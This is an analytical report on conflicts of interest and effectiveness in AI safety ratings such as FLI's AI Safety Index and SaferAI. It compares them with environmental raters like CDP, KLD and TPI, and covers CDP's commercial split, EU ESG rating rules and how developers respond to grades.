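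4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. More honest audits also led the plants to pollute less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

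Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The back-checks also depended on a quantity that a second person could measure. Nobody can repeat a judgement about existential safety in the same way, but a second team could rescore a random sample of SaferAI's criteria, or check whether a developer ran a test on the date it reported.

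Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations have the expertise to assess an advanced AI developer. Developers still choose their own embedded assessors, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. A central fund that paid those assessors would remove one source of pressure on them, even if the fund had only three or four to choose from.

### Where CDP's money comes from

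CDP receives all four kinds of funding. The figures below come from CDP Worldwide's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), which covers the main charity and its subsidiaries for the year to March 2025.

| Source | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from foundations and governments | 24.1 | 40% |
| Payments from CDP's sister organisations in North America and Europe | 11.4 | 19% |
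| Fees from companies that answer the questionnaire | 7.4 | 12% |
| Corporate memberships and partnerships | 7.2 | 12% |
| Science Based Targets initiative | 4.0 | 7% |
| Sponsorship and other services | 2.7 | 4% |
| Data partnerships | 2.5 | 4% |
| Investor memberships and fees | 0.7 | 1% |
| Other | 0.4 | 1% |

Companies paid ten times as much in questionnaire fees as investors paid in memberships and fees. The true share from rated companies is higher than 12%, because the sister organisations collect money from companies in their own regions and pass some of it on. An exact figure is impossible because corporate memberships include companies that want help with their answers and large buyers that want data on their suppliers.

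CDP Worldwide's funding is shifting from grants towards company fees. Income from questionnaire fees rose by 41% in a year, while grants fell by about a fifth from an unusually high level. CDP has also committed to improving its finances by "delivering value to our commercial customers". Technical faults in its new reporting platform had already hurt renewals, so it has seen that it can lose income when companies are unhappy.

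Donors also have influence. A representative of the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, one of CDP's largest donors, sits on CDP's board of trustees, which gives the foundation a say in strategy. CDP's scoring team, however, writes the scoring rules.

The Science Based Targets initiative created a less obvious conflict of interest. It charges companies to validate their emissions targets, and CDP gives companies credit for validated targets when it grades them. Until the initiative became a separate charity in December 2024, CDP was earning money from a service that could improve a company's CDP grade. Validation may well deserve the credit, but this is easier to believe now that the initiative is separate.

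### Charging companies and helping them improve

CDP introduced a fee for companies in 2016, initially $975 a year in North America and Western Europe, saying it needed a small contribution from companies and investors to keep growing. According to Trellis' *Companies react to CDP’s new reporting fee* (2016), most companies in a survey planned to keep reporting, and many objected more to the principle than to the amount. Some thought it "a bit disingenuous" to charge them after they had done all the work, and wanted the people who used the data to pay.

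In 2026, CDP's cheapest option for a North American company costs $3,250, and its enhanced option costs $7,650. CDP's *FAQs* give lower prices for some other regions. Companies are generally exempt from the fee if only their customers or banks have asked them to respond.

The company has to pay or request an invoice before it submits its answers, and CDP does not give refunds, so the company can't withhold payment until it sees its grade. It can still decide not to return the following year, which puts CDP under the same pressure that Gujarat's auditors felt.

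The enhanced fee buys benefits that are in tension with CDP's independence: a "CDP Supporter" badge, a quotation from a CDP director for the company's publicity, and an introduction to a CDP-accredited consultant. None of these directly raises the company's grade, but a customer who sees the badge and quotation in an advertisement could easily mistake them for praise of the company's environmental record.

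CDP also sells membership of a programme called Reporter Services, which includes a final review of a company's draft answers before the deadline. This is open to criticism because CDP later scores the answers. CDP has some defence against a charge of favouring paying customers, since automated systems now do most of the scoring and outside partners help only with written answers. But a company that paid for a review may still earn more of the available points than one that didn't.

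CDP's accredited consultants offer similar help. CDP's *Demonstrate Environmental Leadership With Our Accredited Solutions Providers* (2025) promotes them and invites companies to join CDP's A List. One of the firms, Tokio Marine dR, explains CDP's scoring methods to clients, helps prepare their answers and reviews the results. Good advice may lead a company to measure emissions it had ignored, or it may only help the company describe the same conduct better.

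CDP deals with some of this by barring scoring partners from scoring companies they have helped. Its *Policy on conflicts of interest relating to the scoring of responses* (2016) also bans funding meant to influence a score and provides for the instant dismissal of staff or trustees who interfere for personal gain. These rules address bribery, but not a rater's ordinary wish to keep thousands of paying companies happy, which may influence even people who are trying to be fair.

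### What CDP's split changes

On 11 June 2026, CDP (2026) announced that it would split into a commercial company, which keeps the name CDP, and a charitable organisation called CDP Foundation. Permira, an investment firm with about €90 billion in committed capital, would back the company. Holder (2026) reported on 1 December, in *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities*, that the transition was complete.

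| | CDP | CDP Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Permira and the Foundation | None, since it is a group of nonprofits |
| Main work | Runs the questionnaire and sells data and services | Turns environmental science into proposals for what companies should disclose |
| Money from the deal | New investment from Permira | Proceeds from the transaction, and continuing ownership of shares |
| Role in the questionnaire | Operates it | Provides principles and priorities for the questions |

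ESG Dive reported that Permira had acquired a majority stake, but the two sides did not disclose the price or the exact ownership split. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal, says the existing charity, CDP Worldwide, keeps the Foundation's shares and is represented on the company's board.

It is less clear who controls scoring. CDP's announcement tasks the Foundation with "informing the evolution of CDP's question bank", which is not a veto. Permira (2026) goes further, describing the Foundation as driving "strategic principles and methodologies". A Joint Operating Committee will discuss joint decisions and put them into practice. *What CDP’s commercial split means for your disclosure and score* (Catillon, 2026) assures companies that the Foundation keeps control of the scoring method, but neither CDP nor Permira promised this when they announced the deal, and Catillon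 works for a consultancy that sells advice on CDP responses.

The difference matters because grades depend on how many points each answer earns and where each grade begins, as well as on the questions. CDP can change its pass marks until it releases the results. An owner who wanted to please customers could lower the threshold for an A without changing any of the scientific questions.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of ownership affects ratings. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) reports that after Moody's and S&P bought ESG rating agencies, the agencies began giving higher ratings to companies that already paid their new owners for credit ratings. The effect was larger for companies that did more business with the new owners. Permira does not sell credit ratings, but it owns companies in many industries, and CDP may have to grade some of them.

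The Foundation's shares are an imperfect safeguard. Its board representative can object to a bad decision, but the Foundation also gains if the company becomes more valuable. CDP Turkey expects the company to provide consulting as well as run the disclosure system, which creates a further conflict because the same business could advise companies and grade them.

CDP published its 2026 A List within days of the split. According to Sustainability Online, 12 more companies than a year earlier received an A in all three subjects. The share of assessed companies on the list rose to 6%, from the 4% that Catillon gives for 2025. This evidence doesn't show that Permira caused the increase. Companies may have improved, and CDP offered small businesses their own A grade for the first time in 2026, which could affect the count. CDP could check whether its scoring had become more lenient by rescoring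 a sample of the 2025 answers under the 2026 rules and publishing the results.

CDP gives two main reasons for the split. It wanted more money for technology than it could raise as a charity, and it says the "evolving regulatory environment" required it to change its structure. It does not name the regulation, but the EU's new rules on ESG ratings are an obvious candidate.

### TPI's investors and university

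TPI has a simpler arrangement. Investors fund it and use its results, and researchers at the London School of Economics do the assessments. TPI publishes them for free, so it avoids the usual drawback of user funding, which is that people who don't pay, such as campaigners, can't see the results.

TPI can annoy a steelmaker without losing funding, because the steelmaker does not pay for the assessment. Investors have more complicated interests. A pension fund wants to know about climate risk before it buys shares, but a bad assessment could lower the price of shares it already owns. Investors who belong to banking groups may also dislike a harsh assessment of their parent bank. The university's involvement helps protect the assessments from this pressure, since its researchers would damage their reputations if they changed results to please a funder.

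FTSE Russell, which collects TPI's evidence, has its own commercial interest. It sells stock market indices, and its parent runs the London Stock Exchange, where some of the assessed companies list their shares. TPI's requirement for public evidence reduces the risk of bias, because outsiders can check the documents.

### FLI's donors and campaigns

FLI depends on philanthropy. Its largest publicly known gift came in 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. A rater with a gift of that size can risk offending almost anyone because it doesn't have to ask for money every year. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research in 2015, and his company xAI still received an F in 2026.

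FLI's connections to two of the companies in the Index deserve more attention. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and was an early investor in DeepMind. Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder, has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Anthropic has the highest grade and Google DeepMind the third highest.

This does not show that the grades are biased. FLI's outside reviewers decide them, and SaferAI also put Anthropic first. But an investor in Anthropic could gain from a good safety rating, particularly now that the company's shares trade publicly. FLI should print such interests beside the grades, including whether the people concerned still own shares, so that readers learn about them from FLI and not from someone trying to discredit the Index.

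FLI's campaigning raises a different problem. In December 2025, FLI's press release *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the new grades and quoted FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and lobbied against binding standards. Two months later, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. A company that opposes the campaign could reasonably wonder whether its opposition will affect its score for how it responds to proposed laws.

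The clearest case is the indicator on which companies score higher for endorsing FLI's own statement on superintelligence. The chief executive of Z.ai and more than 120,000 other people had signed the statement by December 2025.

If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, the endorsement could add at most about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, and so could answering FLI's survey. Either could explain Z.ai's narrow lead over Alibaba Cloud in 2026.

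FLI can fairly reply that it is open about what it wants, that outside experts give the grades, and that readers can inspect the evidence those experts used. A campaigner may also know the subject better than a neutral organisation and care enough to keep producing ratings. Many people trust consumer groups to test products even though they also lobby for consumer protection laws.

An outside panel makes it hard for FLI's staff to raise or lower a grade, but the staff still choose the panel, the indicators and the evidence. Publishing the evidence does not help a company that loses points for saying it disagrees with a policy.

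FLI could remove the endorsement from the score and report it separately. This would barely change the scores, because the indicator has so little weight, and it would remove one of the critics' best arguments against the Index.

### SaferAI's work for G42

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked the framework third out of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this in their study, so readers can discount the result, but they cannot tell by how much.

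The marks could be biased even if SaferAI was honest. Its staff have firm views about what a framework should contain. If they help a company write one, the framework will probably contain those things and score well. A different adviser might have produced an equally safe framework that scored lower.

G42's third place depends heavily on its 38% for risk governance, the second-highest mark in that dimension. If governance were left out, its average would fall from 24% to about 20%, and it would drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. An independent marker should check the governance mark first, although this dependence does not mean the mark is wrong.

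Under CDP's rules, a scoring partner that had helped G42 would have had to pass G42's scoring to someone else. SaferAI could have asked researchers at another organisation to mark G42's framework using its published criteria, or left G42 out of the ranking and published its marks separately. Either option would have taken few resources and protected the other eleven results from suspicion.

Raters would best protect their independence by refusing to advise any company, but companies would then lose the help of some of the few people who know how to write a good safety framework. If SaferAI's advice made G42's practices safer, the public may have gained more from it than from one more independent rating.

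### What happened to AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch had no funders or clients to please, so Stein-Perlman could criticise every company and publish without anyone's approval.

The same freedom left the site fragile. When it launched in 2024, Stein-Perlman was looking for an institution to take it on and volunteers to help with research and web design. Whether it remained close to a full-time project would depend on feedback. No institution took the site over, and updates ended in September 2025.

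A rater that shuts down for lack of money can't check whether companies keep their promises, some of which may not fall due for years. Funding with disclosed conflicts of interest is therefore better than no funding, provided that no single funder can end the work. A donor could help by committing five years of funding at the start, with no right to withdraw it because of a grade.

### Regulation of ESG raters

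The EU has begun to regulate these conflicts for ESG ratings. Regulation 2024/3005 has applied since 2 July 2026 and puts ESG rating providers under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Providers based in the EU generally need ESMA's authorisation, and those based elsewhere have separate routes.

The regulation requires raters to publish information about their methods and data sources, manage and disclose conflicts of interest, and handle complaints, but it doesn't prescribe how they score companies. A rater may not sell consulting from the same legal entity that issues its ratings. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover.

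The regulation separates advice from grading but still lets raters charge the companies they rate, so it leaves in place the incentive that Gujarat removed with its central fund. The ban on combined services could matter a good deal for CDP. If the new company sells both consulting and ratings in the EU, it will probably have to put them in separate legal entities, though these could have the same owner.

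AI safety ratings could fall under the same rules. The regulation treats a score on environmental, social, human rights or governance matters as an ESG rating if it uses a set method and ranking system, whatever the provider calls it. A grade for how an AI developer treats whistleblowers or limits harm to the public seems to meet that definition.

FLI and SaferAI are probably exempt for now, because the regulation doesn't cover ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. Either would find it harder to claim the exemption if it began charging developers for grades or selling detailed results to investors. A company that sold AI safety ratings to European pension funds would probably need authorisation.

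## How companies respond to being rated

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hopes its grades will push AI developers to become safer, but a developer with a poor grade has cheaper options. Suppose it gets a D for how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. It could:

- run better tests before its next release;
- publish the results of tests it was already running;
- pick tests its models will do well on, or train the models on questions like the rater's;
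- stop answering the rater's questions, and perhaps attack the rating in public.

Any of the first three could raise the grade, but only the first improves the testing. Publishing existing results still has some value, because outsiders can then look for mistakes.

### Whether environmental ratings reduced pollution

Much of the best evidence concerns KLD, an American agency that began rating companies on their social and environmental conduct in the early 1990s. KLD rated companies without being asked to, and when it expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, researchers could compare the many newly rated companies with those that still had no rating. Large American polluters also have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers had emissions data that did not come from KLD.

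Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred companies. They expected a poor rating to have the most effect, especially where a company could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Companies with poor ratings did improve more than those with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply.

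Sharkey and Bromley also studied KLD's environmental ratings. They tracked the pounds of toxic chemicals that companies released each year, and compared companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 with companies that stayed unrated. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they found that companies cut emissions after KLD rated them, whether the rating was good or bad. In highly regulated industries, unrated companies also changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their competitors, perhaps because managers expected their own companies to be rated next.

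The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a bad rating matters more than a good one, but both found some of their effects mainly in highly regulated industries, where a company with a bad reputation has more to fear from officials. AI developers have only recently come under comparable laws, so the KLD results may overstate the effect a scorecard could have had on them before 2026.

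The effect of a rating is also harder to measure when unrated companies react to it. If rated companies cut emissions by 8% and unrated ones cut them by 3% because they expect a rating soon, simply comparing the two groups gives an effect of five percentage points when the true figure is eight.

### When a good rating makes companies worse

Favorable ratings can have the opposite of their intended effect. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos describe a case in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). In the early 1990s, KLD rated large American companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity, hoping that the others would give more to earn the label.

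The companies KLD had called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from an average of just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. The other companies did not respond.

The same pattern could have arisen by chance, since companies often do worse after an unusually good year. Lewis and Carlos think this is unlikely, because the gap in giving between the two groups had lasted for many years before the ratings began. They think the pattern arose because many investors at the time wanted managers to maximise profits, so executives did not want a reputation for giving money away. Financial analysts and institutional investors did later penalise companies with favourable ratings.

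An AI developer could face similar pressure if its investors or customers think safety work slows it down. Anthropic has come first in every edition of FLI's Index, and there is no sign that this has embarrassed it. Raters should still watch the best performers as closely as the worst, because companies that are ahead can cut back their safety work to their competitors' level.

### Who answers questionnaires, and what they leave out

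CDP's questionnaire is voluntary, so its data are harder to interpret than KLD's ratings. *Institutional Investors, Climate Disclosure, and Carbon Emissions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study of more than 7,000 listed companies in 51 countries from 2003 to 2020. In the study, companies were more likely to answer the questionnaire if investors that support CDP owned more of their shares.

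Emissions also fell as disclosure rose. But according to IESE Insight, a business school's research magazine, the researchers concede that companies may have cut emissions and disclosed more to attract investors who care about the environment.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose six of ten companies have already ordered cleaner equipment that will cut their emissions by 10%, and the other four will make no cuts. Five of the six answer the questionnaire because they have good news to report, and one of the other four also answers. The companies that answer will cut emissions by 8.3% on average, and those that don't will cut them by 2.5%. Answering appears to more than triple the cuts, although it has no effect on any company's emissions.

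Grewal, in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, avoided part of this problem by studying companies that already published their emissions before a law required everyone to. The public learned little new about these companies from the law, but the companies could now see how they compared with competitors that hadn't published their emissions before. They then cut their total emissions and their emissions intensity, and the change in a company's ranking after the law predicted the size of its cuts. Some managers may have discovered that a company they had thought was about average was near the bottom.

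If AI developers react the same way, laws that force those that disclose less to publish could make scorecards more effective, because the leaders would also have more competitors to compare themselves with.

Companies that answer can still leave out the most damaging information. Stanny (2013) found that companies often responded to CDP but didn't disclose how much they emitted or how they had calculated it. Researchers call this selective disclosure. For example, if a company has ten kinds of environmental impact, one of which causes 80% of the damage, it could report the other nine and disclose 90% of its impacts but only 20% of the damage.

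*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, examined selective disclosure at 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It found that the most environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny, possibly because they expected to be caught. The finding is mildly encouraging for AI, because the developers of the most capable models also attract the most attention from journalists and researchers.

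More disclosure does not necessarily lead to better conduct. Li and colleagues linked rising CDP disclosure scores to slightly worse emissions intensity, and they suspect that many companies in rich countries disclose more to cover up poor performance. Raters of AI developers can guard against this by deciding in advance which few facts matter most and giving little credit for a long report that omits them.

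### FLI's scores over four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, on 11 December 2024. Anthropic came first with a C, and United Nations University called it the "lone bright spot". Meta came last, and Tom's Guide ran the headline *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The table gives only letter grades for that edition because its method differed most from those of later editions.

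| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
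| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Of the companies FLI has graded more than once, only Meta has improved in every edition, and each of the others has fallen back at least once. The average score of the seven companies in all of the last three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64 in the second half of 2025, then fell to 1.47, only 0.07 points higher than a year earlier.

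Changes in method could explain much of this movement. Between July and December 2025, FLI moved its lobbying indicator from Governance & Accountability to Information Sharing. It also replaced two tests of how well models resist attack and began scoring companies on whether they had signed the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B- in the December edition. Anthropic had a good record on lobbying, so moving that indicator may have lowered the grade even if the company's governance had not changed.

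DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores rose most in December 2025. That winter the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had praised Chinese companies for practices required by their government, such as labelling AI-generated content. In the previous edition of its ratings, the institute had warned that its indicators suited Western habits of self-governance better than Chinese ones. The scores may have risen simply because reviewers gave the companies more credit for obeying the law.

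Rankings are even less reliable as a sign of progress. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth in July 2026. Meta's score improved, but the company would have finished fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below that.

SaferAI gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores in July 2025 than in October 2024, but it had narrowed what it counted between the two ratings, so the drop is just as hard to interpret.

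Longer experience with ratings has not made developers reliably more open either. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the third edition of Stanford's transparency index, which is older than FLI's index, found companies had become less transparent. The scores don't show whether companies would have disclosed even less without the index.

### What companies did after FLI's recommendations

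A better way to look for an effect is to check what companies did about specific recommendations. FLI publishes recommendations for each company beside its grades, so outsiders can later check whether the company followed them. The table tracks four of these recommendations up to June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition.

| Recommendation | Companies FLI asked | Companies that did it | Other likely causes |
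|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic | California's SB 53, a separate campaign, OpenAI's example |
| Publish a safety framework, or improve a draft (July 2025) | DeepSeek, xAI, Z.ai | xAI | Promises at the Seoul summit, SB 53 |
| Answer FLI's survey (December 2025) | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | Meta | New leadership at Meta |
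| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (July 2025) | All seven companies in that edition | None | – |

In all, three of the seventeen requests succeeded. The companies met some of the easier ones and none of the hardest, much as Chatterji and Toffel would have predicted.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most promising candidate for a change prompted by the rating. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing its full policy. In survey answers released with the next edition, Anthropic said it had a private policy and expected "to share more publicly in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). By 18 December, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*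 (2025).

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy partial. It had been running its own campaign for AI companies to publish such policies, but it also helped FLI research their quality, so the campaign and the rating were not fully separate sources of pressure.

SB 53 took effect two weeks after Anthropic published the policy. The law bans retaliation and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, but it does not require developers to publish their policies. The most likely explanation is that the law determined when Anthropic finished its policy, and FLI and AIWI helped persuade the company to publish it.

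Anthropic gained little from doing what FLI had asked. Its governance grade rose from B- to B, but its overall score fell by 0.01 because it received lower grades in other areas.

FLI says OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the company had used very restrictive agreements to stop former employees from criticising it. The published policy dates from October 2024, two months before FLI's first grades, so the scandal is a better explanation for it than the grades are.

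**Safety frameworks** probably result more from government pressure than from ratings. xAI had a draft when FLI asked it to do better, and published a formal version within months. But xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit, and SB 53 was about to require one. FLI itself links the latest round of updates to approaching American and European deadlines. All five companies with frameworks in July 2026 were American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. FLI had also asked DeepSeek and Z.ai for frameworks, but neither had published one.

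In one case the company gives the cause itself. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" and cited SB 53's requirements as the reason.

FLI can most safely take credit for companies answering its survey, since no law or scandal required them to. Five of the eight companies responded for the December 2025 edition, which Cumming called a "win for transparency". Meta also responded in 2026. FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take advanced AI risks more seriously after a change of leadership, so the survey may have reached people who were already willing to answer it.

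xAI went the other way and stopped answering. That could be a reaction to its D in December, but SpaceX had bought the company in February 2026, about eleven weeks before FLI sent out the survey. New owners often stop things that they see no use for.

### Replies from the companies, and better answers without better conduct

Companies responded to FLI in different ways. Mistral disputed the method and said that the Index penalised open models. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing. Meta used the survey to describe a procedure it was still developing, under which employees' reports about AI risks would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint about the Chief AI Officer could therefore reach the person it concerned. FLI gave Meta zero out of ten on whether it had a separate channel for complaints about executives.

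FLI scores the quality of whistleblowing policies on 29 items and averages them by category. The items are public, so a company can see exactly what to add. For example, Anthropic got zero on one item because it didn't promise to acknowledge a report within seven days, while OpenAI got full marks on it. If Anthropic added that promise, its score would rise from about 5.7 to 6.1 out of ten. The score would rise by the same amount whether Anthropic kept the promise, which would be a real improvement, or added it only for the marks and then ignored it, which would be gaming.

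A company can also score well without publishing its policy. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 5.6, largely because of its survey answers, and gave OpenAI slightly less, 5.4, for a published policy. The institute publishes the survey answers, but outsiders cannot check Google's description against the policy itself.

Meta's score of 4.7 for its policy is also a poor guide to how it treats its critics. Meta sought and obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. FLI has a separate indicator for a company's record with whistleblowers, and reviewers used it to mark Meta down. Scoring conduct as well as policy is probably the best defence against companies gaming the ratings, though it works only when the conduct becomes public.

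### How to tell whether a rating had an effect

Nine companies are too few for the methods researchers used on KLD's ratings. Suppose four of the nine improve after the July 2026 grades, and three of those four are among the five companies with a D- or worse. This would be weak evidence that bad grades had worked, because if the improvements were spread among the companies at random, at least three of the four would fall in the bottom five about 36% of the time. Even all four would fall there by chance 4% of the time.

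FLI could learn more by counting practices instead of companies. It could list, say, 20 practices that it recommends and 20 that it doesn't mention but that would be about as hard for companies to adopt, and record the date of every change. Suppose companies made three changes to the recommended practices in the six months before the grades and eight in the six months after, while changes to the other practices rose from two to four. Changes to the recommended practices rose by five, but two of those would probably have happened anyway, so the rating may have caused the other three.

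The comparison works only if the two lists are similar. A law that covers most of the recommended practices and few of the others would produce the same result. FLI could prevent this by pairing similar practices, recommending one from each pair at random, and holding the other back for one edition. It should do this only with minor practices, such as publishing yearly whistleblowing statistics or the number of staff who work on safety, because it would be wrong to hold back a warning about a serious danger for the sake of an experiment.

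FLI can also test the effect of its grades on newly rated companies. Mistral received its first grade in July 2026, so FLI can compare what Mistral publishes over the following year with what it published before, and with what similar ungraded developers, such as Cohere, publish. Some of those developers may also change their behavior because they expect FLI to grade them next, as KLD's unrated companies apparently did.

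The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. FLI already asks them dozens of questions, and could add one about which changes they have made since the last edition, when they decided on each, and why. A company might flatter FLI by crediting its ratings for a change, so FLI should also ask for a dated document. A memo dated before the grades came out would show that the company had already decided to make the change.
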